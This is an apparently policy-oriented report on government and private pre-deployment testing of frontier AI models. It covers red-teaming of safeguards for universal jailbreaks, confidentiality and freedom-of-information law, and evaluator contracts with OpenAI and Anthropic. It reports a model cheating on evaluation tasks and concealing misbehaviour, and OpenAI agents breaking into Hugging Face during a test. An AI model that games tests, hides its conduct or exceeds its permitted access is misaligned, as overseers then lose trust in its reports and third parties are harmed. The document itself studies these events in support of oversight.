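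The light tier's automated tests can also miss a change, in which case nobody starts the slower work. UK AISI treats the reliability of the quick tests as an open scientific question, and it called the scheme a pilot and an ideal to work towards. The institutes did not say which tier the 2024 joint tests belonged to.

To save time, UK AISI writes much of its report before it gets access to the model. Staff design the experiments, describe the methods and scoring, and draft the kind of headline statements they expect to make. Senior researchers and outside advisers can then review the plan without time pressure. Once access begins, staff mainly have to adapt their software, run the tests and fill in the results. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, also makes it harder for testers to pick an analysis afterwards because it makes the model look good or alarming.

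The o1 report may reflect this practice. It was published 13 days after the release, but in it US AISI and UK AISI refer to mitigations that "will be implemented" in the public version, so they probably wrote that passage before the release.

UK AISI was also considering whether to do most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembled the final one. This would produce findings sooner, but the company could object that they did not apply to the model it was about to release. The institute had not decided how similar the two models would need to be. It also had not fully worked out how to tell a developer about findings that might involve national security, so a company may not always receive everything the testers learned.

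### Repeated feedback in 2025

By 2025, the institutes were also doing work with both companies that depended less on release dates. They tested safeguards, reported weaknesses, waited for the developer to fix them and tested again.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototype safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for dangerous content. The testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week and worked directly with its technical teams.

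The testers' main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI received a dozen or more vulnerability reports. It responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content. In one case, it changed settings that testers had found let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI also built special test versions of its systems in response to UK AISI's findings, so each set of findings shaped the next test.

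OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent describes four rounds of testing and repair before the product's release. During these rounds, the government testers identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would give the testers the updated system for further testing. The testers had apparently not yet confirmed every repair when the card came out.

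The same card gives a rare indication of who else inside the company learned of such findings. Its chapter on biological safeguards, which includes the seven attacks, publicly summarizes an internal report. The company's safety advisory group drew on that report when it found that the safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently, so it probably saw some account of the government findings first. It is unknown whether the group read about each attack or only a sentence saying that engineers had fixed them.

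CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its attack testing on the released version. It found two flaws, which OpenAI quickly fixed, that could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws and learned otherwise only through further work, so testers who stopped on release day might have recorded them as harmless.

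Anthropic described similar work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. During critical phases, they were in daily contact with Anthropic.

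Some of the findings led to patches. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that fixing the single attack was not enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind it. A change of that size is hard to make in the last days before a launch, which is a strong reason to start testing early and test repeatedly.

The institutes also commented on how Anthropic judged risk, including what evidence it needed, how it monitored released models and how quickly it could respond to problems. These findings concern the company's decisions more than its code, so they would be at least as useful to senior managers as to engineers. Anthropic did not say who received them.

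Close cooperation makes the results harder for outsiders to interpret. OpenAI switched off its system for banning abusive accounts during the tests and gave UK AISI information that ordinary attackers lack. A dozen vulnerabilities found under those conditions don't mean that criminals could easily have found as many. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger as a result of the work.

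Nearly all of this information comes from the two companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The institutes wrote the public reports in 2024, but in 2025 both issued short statements that gave no figures of their own and referred readers to the companies' blog posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Neither institute said which weaknesses it had reported or whether any remained unfixed.

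Repeated testing continued in 2026. UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious hacking and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it routinely reproduces each reported jailbreak, reduces the risk and tests again, including after release.

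## What must be kept confidential and who in government may see results

During the repeated tests of 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards and an internal policy, and UK AISI gave OpenAI attacks that worked. Each side then held information that the other wanted kept confidential. The developers' confidentiality agreements are not public, so this section relies on two NIST templates, the general law and UK AISI's public account of its practice. These sources explain fairly well how a government can keep results from outsiders, but much less well which officials may see them.

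### Four kinds of secret

A developer's trade secrets include a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), its training methods and the design of its safeguards. The developer mainly wants to keep these from rival companies, which could copy the work without paying for it. Rivals and investors would also like to know when a new model is coming, so even the fact that a test is under way may be confidential.

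Evaluators need to keep their test methods from the developer, which could train a model on the questions, even by accident. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) cites the risk of manipulation as the institute's reason for keeping its methodology confidential.

Dangerous technical detail is anything that would help someone do harm, such as the commands used to break into the server in the earlier hospital example. Only the people who can repair the fault and those who check the repair should have it. But the repairers may work for a third company, here the server's maker, which has no part in the testing agreement. The commands are fairly harmless once the maker has fixed the flaw and hospitals have installed the update, whereas a recipe for a chemical weapon stays dangerous.

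Classified information is material that a government has formally restricted to protect national security, and only people with a clearance and a reason to see it may have access. A test can involve classified information from the start, if a specialist writes questions from secret intelligence, or at the end, if officials classify the results. An official list of the US categories, in records that U.S. Right to Know (2023) published, includes foreign government information, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The results of testing a model's hacking ability could plausibly fit the last two.

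The hospital report could contain all of these. It might describe the model's safeguards, the tester's copy of the server and the commands that worked, and it might include a classified paragraph if an intelligence agency already knew about the flaw. A single confidentiality rule for the whole report would be too strict for some pages and too loose for others.

### NIST's consortium template

The most detailed public text on confidentiality is a template cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that NIST wrote in 2023 for its AI Safety Institute Consortium. The consortium is a large group of companies, universities and other organisations that help NIST work out how to measure AI. NIST has since renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its focus, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), but still requires members to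 sign a CRADA.

The consortium template covers only a developer's work in the consortium. It does not govern how Anthropic, OpenAI or any other developer submits a model for testing. Clause 4.6 leaves national security testing of specific models to separate agreements, and a consortium member can also have a testing agreement.

Under Article 4, a member that wants protection for its proprietary information has to label it. That makes sense for documents, because the owner knows best what is secret. It works less well for tests, because a company cannot label a weakness that nobody has found yet. A testing agreement would need some other rule for new findings.

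The promise of confidentiality has an exception for records that freedom of information law requires NIST to release, a duty NIST cannot sign away. Article 4 also provides for the exchange of results. A similar clause in a testing agreement could give the developer a right to the findings, whereas in 2024 NIST announced only that it "plans to provide feedback".

The article allows 30 days for review before publication, which gives the other party time to spot proprietary information in the draft. A review that long would have been hard to fit into the joint tests of 2024. The institutes published their o1 report on 18 December, so OpenAI would have needed the text by 18 November, 17 days before it released the model. OpenAI either saw a draft that early, had a shorter review, or had no review.

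Article 4 also protects whistleblowers. NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement*, a template for a separate research programme called ARIA, contains a clause of this kind. The clause preserves, but does not add to, employees' existing legal rights to communicate with Congress and to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general. A NIST employee who believes that managers have suppressed an alarming result therefore does not have to treat the agreement as a ban on reporting it.

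The ARIA template allows far more publication than the consortium's. A company lets NIST connect members of the public to its chatbot, and NIST may publish the anonymised conversations and scores at its discretion, or share them with other companies in the programme. The company may publish its own chatbot's replies but not the rest of the logs. NIST must delete the company's software and access credentials within 60 days of the project's end, except for one copy that it may keep to prove compliance. The tests involve low-stakes tasks, such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers, and the template prohibits using the tests for oversight or certification.

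Since one agency offers such different terms for different work, the consortium template is weak evidence of what the developers signed. The safest guess is that their agreements include the freedom of information exception, because that law binds NIST whatever it signs. Whistleblower protection is nearly as safe a guess, but the 30-day review is only a possibility.

A slide from a March 2026 presentation provides better evidence. In it, NIST (2026) listed what its memoranda of understanding provide, including "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and develop evaluation methods, but did not specify whom the sharing excludes. One row of the slide pairs the memoranda with frontier developers, and another pairs CRADAs and data transfer agreements with METR, Scale AI and the consortium's more than 290 members. The developers therefore seem to have a different kind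 of agreement from the consortium's, and under US law that difference could decide whether a test score stays secret.

### The law behind the clauses

The main US rule for CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), bans disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that come from the partner, with no time limit. For information that the joint work produces, the laboratory's director "may provide appropriate protections" for up to five years if the information would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from the partner. Those protections can include exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021 an agency has been able to extend the period to as much as 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that could take longer to bring to market.

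Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold records when another statute requires or permits it. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2012) lists the CRADA provision among the statutes courts have accepted.

Companies rely most on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and is privileged or confidential. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that the influential appeals court in Washington defines a trade secret narrowly, as something used in making a product. In 2001 that court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets, because they concerned the finished product. By the same reasoning, a model's training method would be a trade secret, but its score on a hacking test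 would not.

The score might still be confidential commercial information. For more than 40 years, courts generally asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for individual shops' food-stamp sales. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information now qualifies at least where its owner keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required. A developer could cite the words "confidential sharing" on NIST's slide as evidence that it received such an assurance.

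A bigger obstacle for the developer is the phrase "obtained from a person" in exemption 4. In a 1969 case, a consumer group sought the results of the Veterans Administration's hearing-aid tests. The court held that exemption 4 did not apply, because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. Government staff had produced the test data with their own expertise and equipment. AI testing looks much the same, since the developer supplies a model and government staff produce the scores.

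The exemption does cover a government document that merely summarises a company's information. Some courts have gone further, and in 2004 a federal appeals court held that inspectors' notes on the size, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins were information obtained from the company. A developer's lawyers would cite that ruling to keep test results confidential. The hearing aid case, which a journalist's lawyers would cite, seems a closer match because a hacking score depends heavily on tests that the government designed and on how its staff ran them. The appeals court in Washington, where any requester may sue, has also limited exemption 4 to information that the government did not generate itself.

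For CRADAs, the five-year rule largely closes this gap by treating new results as if the partner had supplied them. A memorandum of understanding may not have the same effect. The rule applies to research "conducted under this chapter", meaning the federal law on technology transfer, and lawyers could dispute whether tests under a memorandum count. If they don't, developers with memoranda get weaker protection for their scores than ordinary members of NIST's consortium, unless the government classifies the scores or finds another exemption.

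### A journalist requests an unpublished report

Suppose a government institute ran the hospital test, in which a model broke into the server in 3 of 20 attempts, and never published its report. A journalist hears about the test and asks for a copy of the report.

In the United States, the request goes to NIST, which by law normally has 20 working days to respond, though agencies often take much longer. NIST would probably notify the developer and ask which passages it considers confidential. It would then go through the report, because an agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. An objection that the score would embarrass the developer would not be enough on its own, because a court has held that harm to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. If the report was a draft, NIST could also cite exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations,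 although purely factual passages are harder to withhold under it.

The Act has no exemption that would cover the commands used to break into the server simply because they are dangerous. To withhold them, NIST would have to get the passage classified, which would bring it under exemption 1, or find another statute that allows it to withhold them. If the journalist lost an appeal within the agency, they could sue. The agency would then have to justify its decision in federal court, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* notes.

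In the United Kingdom, the request goes to DSIT, the institute's parent department, and the usual time limit for a response is also 20 working days. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has absolute and qualified exemptions. Under a qualified exemption, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The department can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a report exists, which might matter if the model is unreleased and not publicly known.

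Section 41, an absolute exemption, covers information that the department obtained from someone else in confidence. It protects what the developer told the testers but, as in the hearing-aid case, probably not what the testers found themselves. Section 43 can cover those findings because it applies when disclosure would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests, whoever produced the information. But it is a qualified exemption, so British officials could withhold the score only if they showed both that harm was likely and that the public interest favoured withholding it. A journalist could argue that the public interest favours disclosure because hospitals run the software and patients depend on it. If the department already planned to publish the report, it could use section 22, another qualified exemption, to make the journalist wait.

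A journalist whose request is refused can ask the department for an internal review, then complain to the information regulator, then go to a tribunal. No court in either country appears to have ruled on a request for an AI test report, so the outcomes below are predictions.

| Part of the report | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account of its safeguards | Probably withheld under exemption 4 | Probably withheld under section 41 |
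| The score of 3 in 20 | Uncertain under exemption 4; easier to withhold if the test was under a CRADA | Section 43, after weighing the public interest |
| The institute's test design | Exemption 4 if an outside company supplied it in confidence; otherwise no clear exemption | Possibly section 36, if release would harm the institute's work |
| The commands that worked | Exemption 1 if classified; otherwise difficult to withhold | Section 24 (national security) or section 31 (preventing crime) |
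| A passage from an intelligence agency | Exemption 1 if classified | Section 23, an absolute exemption |

### How UK AISI protects a test

In daily practice, UK AISI relies less on these laws than on limiting who has access to information. It divides staff by role into groups with different access, keeps a list of each group's members, and lets people see only what they need for their work. It also gives each main AI company and each pre-deployment test its own code name, so an employee who overhears that a test has been delayed should not be able to tell whose model it involves.

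The institute follows the government's existing procedures for commercially sensitive information and adds its own measures, such as regularly hiring people to try to break into the computer systems on which it develops its tests. Such care is needed partly because evaluators can make a model more dangerous, for example by finding a way to remove its safeguards or building software that improves its performance. The evaluator's version could then be more useful to a criminal than the developer's.

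The institute wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, so that its methods stay hidden from them as well. But a company that knows nothing about a test has little reason to trust the result and may be unable to fix any problem the test finds. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it still had to work out with companies how much to share without revealing its full method.

The institute did not explain why it had not yet decided how to tell developers about findings related to national security, but some cases could be difficult. Suppose a model gives ten possible answers to a question about a weapon, and a government specialist knows from secret files that the seventh is correct. Telling the developer which answer to block would reveal the secret to engineers without clearances. The institute could ask the company to block all ten without giving a reason, or keep the finding to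 itself and leave the model as it is. No public document sets out which it would choose or who would decide.

### Sharing within the US government

The o1 test is the clearest documented case of one US agency sharing test results with others. US AISI and UK AISI report that cybersecurity experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed transcripts of the model's attempts at the hacking challenges, so they saw more than its 45 per cent score. The experts gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and on what the model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. The institutes did not say publicly whether this review took place before OpenAI released o1, or whether OpenAI had agreed to it.

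At about the same time, the US institute set up a permanent body for work of this kind. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, with the institute as its chair. The first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and assess risks jointly. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the newer ones.

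According to NIST's March 2026 slides, the taskforce also aims to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". That wording allows agencies to use the findings for their own work, which for the NSA includes spying on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. In the hospital example, the NSA could use the unreported flaw to warn the server's maker or to break into servers of the same type abroad. The government has a separate process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it discovers, but it is unclear whether that process covers flaws that AI models find during tests.

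According to NIST, the outside experts who may join tests under CAISI's May 2026 agreements also regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. A developer that signs with CAISI should therefore expect staff from several agencies to see its results, even if the Commerce Department is the only other party to the agreement.

The Energy Department has its own memorandum with the Commerce Department that lets NIST, the two departments and the national laboratories exchange information "as needed" (Department of Energy, 2024). The laboratories have some of the government's best nuclear expertise, so they are natural partners for testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The two departments did not specify in that passage whether the information includes a developer's test results.

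Sharing a result can also make it harder for the public to obtain. The Justice Department's 2012 list of accepted statutes includes one that protects information about the NSA's functions and organisation. A journalist would probably have a better chance of getting a transcript from NIST than from the NSA, which could argue that its interest in the file reveals something about its work.

### Sharing between governments

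UK AISI gave the US institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results in June 2024, but the public record doesn't show whether it sent the full logs, a report or only a short summary. In the later joint tests, the two institutes could hardly have interpreted the findings together without exchanging at least the main scores.

American freedom of information law treats a British result differently from an American one. The Justice Department's guide includes agencies of foreign governments among the "persons" from whom the government can obtain information. A score that UK AISI produced and sent to Washington could therefore count as information obtained from a person, while a score from NIST's own staff probably would not. To be withheld on that ground, the British score would still have to be commercial and confidential. US officials can also classify foreign government information. If UK AISI and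 NIST ran the same hacking test and got the same score, a journalist in Washington might be able to obtain only NIST's result. In British law, section 27 similarly protects confidential information obtained from another state.

A government that receives a result from another government might share it further. Intelligence services usually require the recipient to ask the original owner before passing anything on. No public document shows whether the institutes have such a rule, so it is unclear whether the US institute needed permission from Britain or Anthropic to show the Sonnet results to another agency.

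A larger group of countries has started by sharing less sensitive material. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. For its first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. This let them compare methods without asking a developer to trust several governments with an unreleased model.

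### Testing without revealing the data

A test would need fewer promises of confidentiality if neither side had to show the other its secrets. On 27 March 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source software for computing on data that stays with its owner. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluating AI systems while the models, data or benchmarks remain confidential.

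With OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, a researcher typically writes code to analyse data that they cannot see. The data's owner checks the code and runs it, and the researcher receives only the approved answer. Testing an unreleased model would require more, because the evaluator also wants to hide the questions. One approach is to run the test inside a sealed part of a computer that neither side can read. The developer would put in the model and the evaluator the questions, and only the score would come out. A non-logging guarantee would then depend on the equipment as well as the developer's word.

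The method has limits even if it works. Both institutes read transcripts to find and repair faults when they tested o1, which testers could not do if a sealed system released only a score. The score would still need the same confidentiality rules, because whoever receives it can pass it on. NIST presents the project as research that will inform voluntary standards, and does not mention a test of any developer's unreleased model in its announcement.

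## Terms for private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research

Freedom of information laws apply to government institutes but not to private evaluators. A contract with the developer, usually a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), mainly determines what METR or Apollo Research may say about an unreleased model, though their wish to be invited back may also play a part. The full contracts do not appear to be public, but OpenAI has published extracts from some of its own, and METR has described the terms of several projects, including their weaknesses.

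### A contract instead of public duties

METR first did work of this kind in early 2023, on GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it worked under an NDA and had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would inform release decisions. METR asked people not to call the work an audit.

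The lack of public accountability matters as much as the missing right. A minister or a congressional committee can ask a government institute why it withheld a finding, and a journalist can request the report. Nobody has a comparable claim on a non-profit like METR. A journalist could ask NIST for any METR report it held, but NIST could probably withhold that report more easily than its own results, as could a British institute.

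### What OpenAI's contracts contain

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the clearest evidence about the contracts, reproducing three extracts that the company calls illustrative. One lets an evaluator use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but the evaluator must leave out OpenAI's confidential information and get the company's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and whatever the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish, so that restriction ends when the model is released, but the evaluator still needs written approval to publish.

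Another extract makes all the evaluator's work for OpenAI and the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator that signed the agreement could not freely publish it, which may help explain why outsiders have seen so few of these contracts.

The remaining extract is less restrictive and seems to come from a different kind of agreement, since it refers to a "researcher" instead of a "supplier". Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The researcher can publish non-commercial findings about the public version of a model without approval, and can disclose what a law or court order requires.

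Suppose an evaluator on the supplier's terms had run the earlier hospital test on an unreleased OpenAI model. The evaluator would need OpenAI's written permission to warn the server's maker or a national cyber agency, because it found the flaw using that model. It would still need approval to publish the score after release. On the researcher's terms, it could repeat the test on the public version and publish without OpenAI's approval, but that version might refuse to attack a server.

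None of the three extracts allows an evaluator to report an alarming result to a government or to the company's directors on its own initiative. They also contain nothing like the whistleblower clause in NIST's templates, although the full contracts may have one.

Apollo Research probably works for OpenAI on similar terms. OpenAI says third-party assessors sign NDAs, and it lists Apollo's report on o1 among the publications it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before they appeared. OpenAI does not say whether the review changed Apollo's text. The list also includes METR's report on GPT-5 and an assessment of that model by Irregular, a security company.

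### Payment and access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or by covering the cost of using its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline, but the company does not name them, so it is unclear whether Apollo accepted.

METR accepts free access and tokens from developers for its evaluations but nothing else, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could operate without any developer's money.

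Access is harder to replace. Of the 15 evaluation reports on METR's list, 12 came from partnerships with developers. METR produced the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. It could test an American model the same way after release and publish whatever it liked, but it probably wouldn't see the model's raw reasoning.

### Who reads the findings

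METR often gives the developer a private report before it publishes a shorter or less detailed one. For GPT-5, it sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025 and published its evaluation six days later. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR could use, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) adds that the private reports contained tentative recommendations and that the companies reviewed the claims in April.

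These accounts name companies as recipients rather than people. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR did identify one group of readers at OpenAI, the communications and legal team that had to approve the public text. METR's account does not show whether the executives who approved the release, or any director, read its findings.

METR also limits which of its own staff can see confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and staff refer to the model by an animal code name such as "playful-panda". Staff also avoid confirming that METR has no access to a model, because outsiders could then work out by elimination which models it can access.

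METR's staff must also base their comments about developers on public information. They may cite a published score, but they should not say that no company has a model close to doing some task, except in official communications. If a developer's public statement were misleading, the people best placed to know might not be allowed to say so. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the US Senate written testimony about AI agent incidents in September 2026, and presumably had to observe the same limits.

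Developers have some reason to insist on this caution. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Correcting, redacting and approving

"Review before publication" can mean that a company may correct factual errors, remove secrets, or approve the conclusions. Only the power to approve conclusions would let it block a sentence that reveals no secrets and that it dislikes but cannot show to be false.

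METR published such a sentence in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion".

If Anthropic could correct only factual errors, it could not remove the sentence, because whether an argument is adequate is a matter of judgement. Anthropic could still show that METR had misread a number, and METR might change its mind after fixing the error.

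A power to remove secrets would not cover the sentence either, because the sentence reveals nothing confidential. But Anthropic had given METR non-public materials for the review, and could ask METR to leave those out. Readers would then see the verdict with fewer of the reasons for it, and a critic could dismiss it more easily.

If a company had the power to approve an evaluator's conclusions, it could refuse to approve them. Even without a refusal, the evaluator could expect an objection and soften a conclusion to "the report would benefit from further evidence", which is also true but much easier to ignore.

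Some conclusions reveal secrets in themselves. "The company's next model is much better at hacking than anything on sale" could be true and important, but readers would learn from it that the model exists and what it can do. A company with only the power to remove secrets could therefore delete the whole sentence. When conclusions rest on non-public evidence, a right to redact can work like a right to approve what is published, even if both sides meant it only to protect trade secrets.

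One partial remedy is to let the evaluator see what the company removes from its own reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts to compare. In 2026, Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developer's work. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report and promised to publish an updated review if the final public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. These terms let Anthropic keep information confidential while preventing it from quietly weakening the public version after METR had endorsed a stronger one.

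### Three METR projects compared

METR published its early work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on 31 January 2025, 101 days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet and 57 days after OpenAI released o1. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment and published a summary on 26 June 2026. On 26 August 2026, it published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

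| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | None | None, but about $400,000 in free model use |
| Access | An early version of o1; terms for Sonnet not stated | Final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers; no use of the main model involved |
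| Who set the scope | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI set the dates; the parties agreed seven questions |
| Who received the findings | Not stated | OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed the public text | OpenAI received a private report; readers not named |
| Company's power over the text | Not stated; OpenAI's usual terms require approval | Approval, including a legal right to block some conclusions | Removal of any non-public information, except the scope and terms |
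| Effect on the text | Not stated | No change to conclusions or tone, according to METR | Some redactions, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

The disclosures became much fuller over time. Readers can learn little about the January 2025 work beyond the partnerships and the absence of payment. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a note on independence, and METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from the report, including details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

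#### GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not be used to approve conclusions about risk (METR, 2026). Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion about risk unless it depended only on information that had since become public, which METR was free to publish.

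OpenAI did approve some unflattering findings. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools, which made its "time horizon" almost impossible to measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that it can complete about half the time. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also wrote that the model had concealed misbehaviour. A company using its approval power to protect its image would probably have objected to some of these findings.

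The terms made it easier for METR to publish a reassuring conclusion than a warning. METR's main conclusion was that it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. Its own measurement was so uncertain that it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had suggested that the model could, METR's warning would have depended on non-public information, and OpenAI could have stopped it.

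METR could have refused to publish a misleadingly positive report. But people could learn something from its silence only if they knew an evaluation had taken place, and METR's confidentiality rules are meant to keep that secret until publication. METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, though it called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

#### The August 2026 investigation

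The terms for the August investigation gave readers a better warning about redactions. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators then tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark each redaction.

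According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes a cut. If the two sides had not agreed on how to describe an important cut, that statement would have had to change. OpenAI could still have removed a sentence it disliked if the sentence relied on secret information, but readers would have learned that something important was missing.

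The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also revised the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say they stand by their claims, but changes in emphasis can affect a busy reader's understanding as much as removing facts would.

The agreed scope probably limited the findings more than the redactions did. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a wider agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the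 data they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

In October 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing the system.

### Criticisms and replies

The sharpest public criticism of these terms came from readers of the August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One commenter on the version posted to the LessWrong forum argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could remove content and, if it disliked the result, could refuse access next time, withdraw the free tokens or invite nobody at all. The commenter wanted OpenAI to grant, or legislators to require, the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane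 crash.

Another reader objected to the small team and the narrow list of questions. The investigators had also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. A third reader defended OpenAI, pointing out that the company had planned a two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice, with more data each time, after they described gaps in what they had seen.

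Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They write that METR needs good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. Such an admission is unusual. No clause on payment or secrecy would remove the pressure to stay on good terms with companies, because an evaluator can soften its wording without the company asking.

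OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, and that it tries to enable publication. METR partly agrees. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and may reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. It also sees value in trying out evaluations before the parties set up formal oversight, which would take longer to negotiate.

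The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control for the August report to count as independent in the way a crash investigation does. But readers still learned some things they could trust, because many parts of the report were damaging to OpenAI, which could have avoided that by inviting nobody. The weakness of the arrangement is that a developer with something worse to hide could invite nobody.

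### Proposed minimum terms

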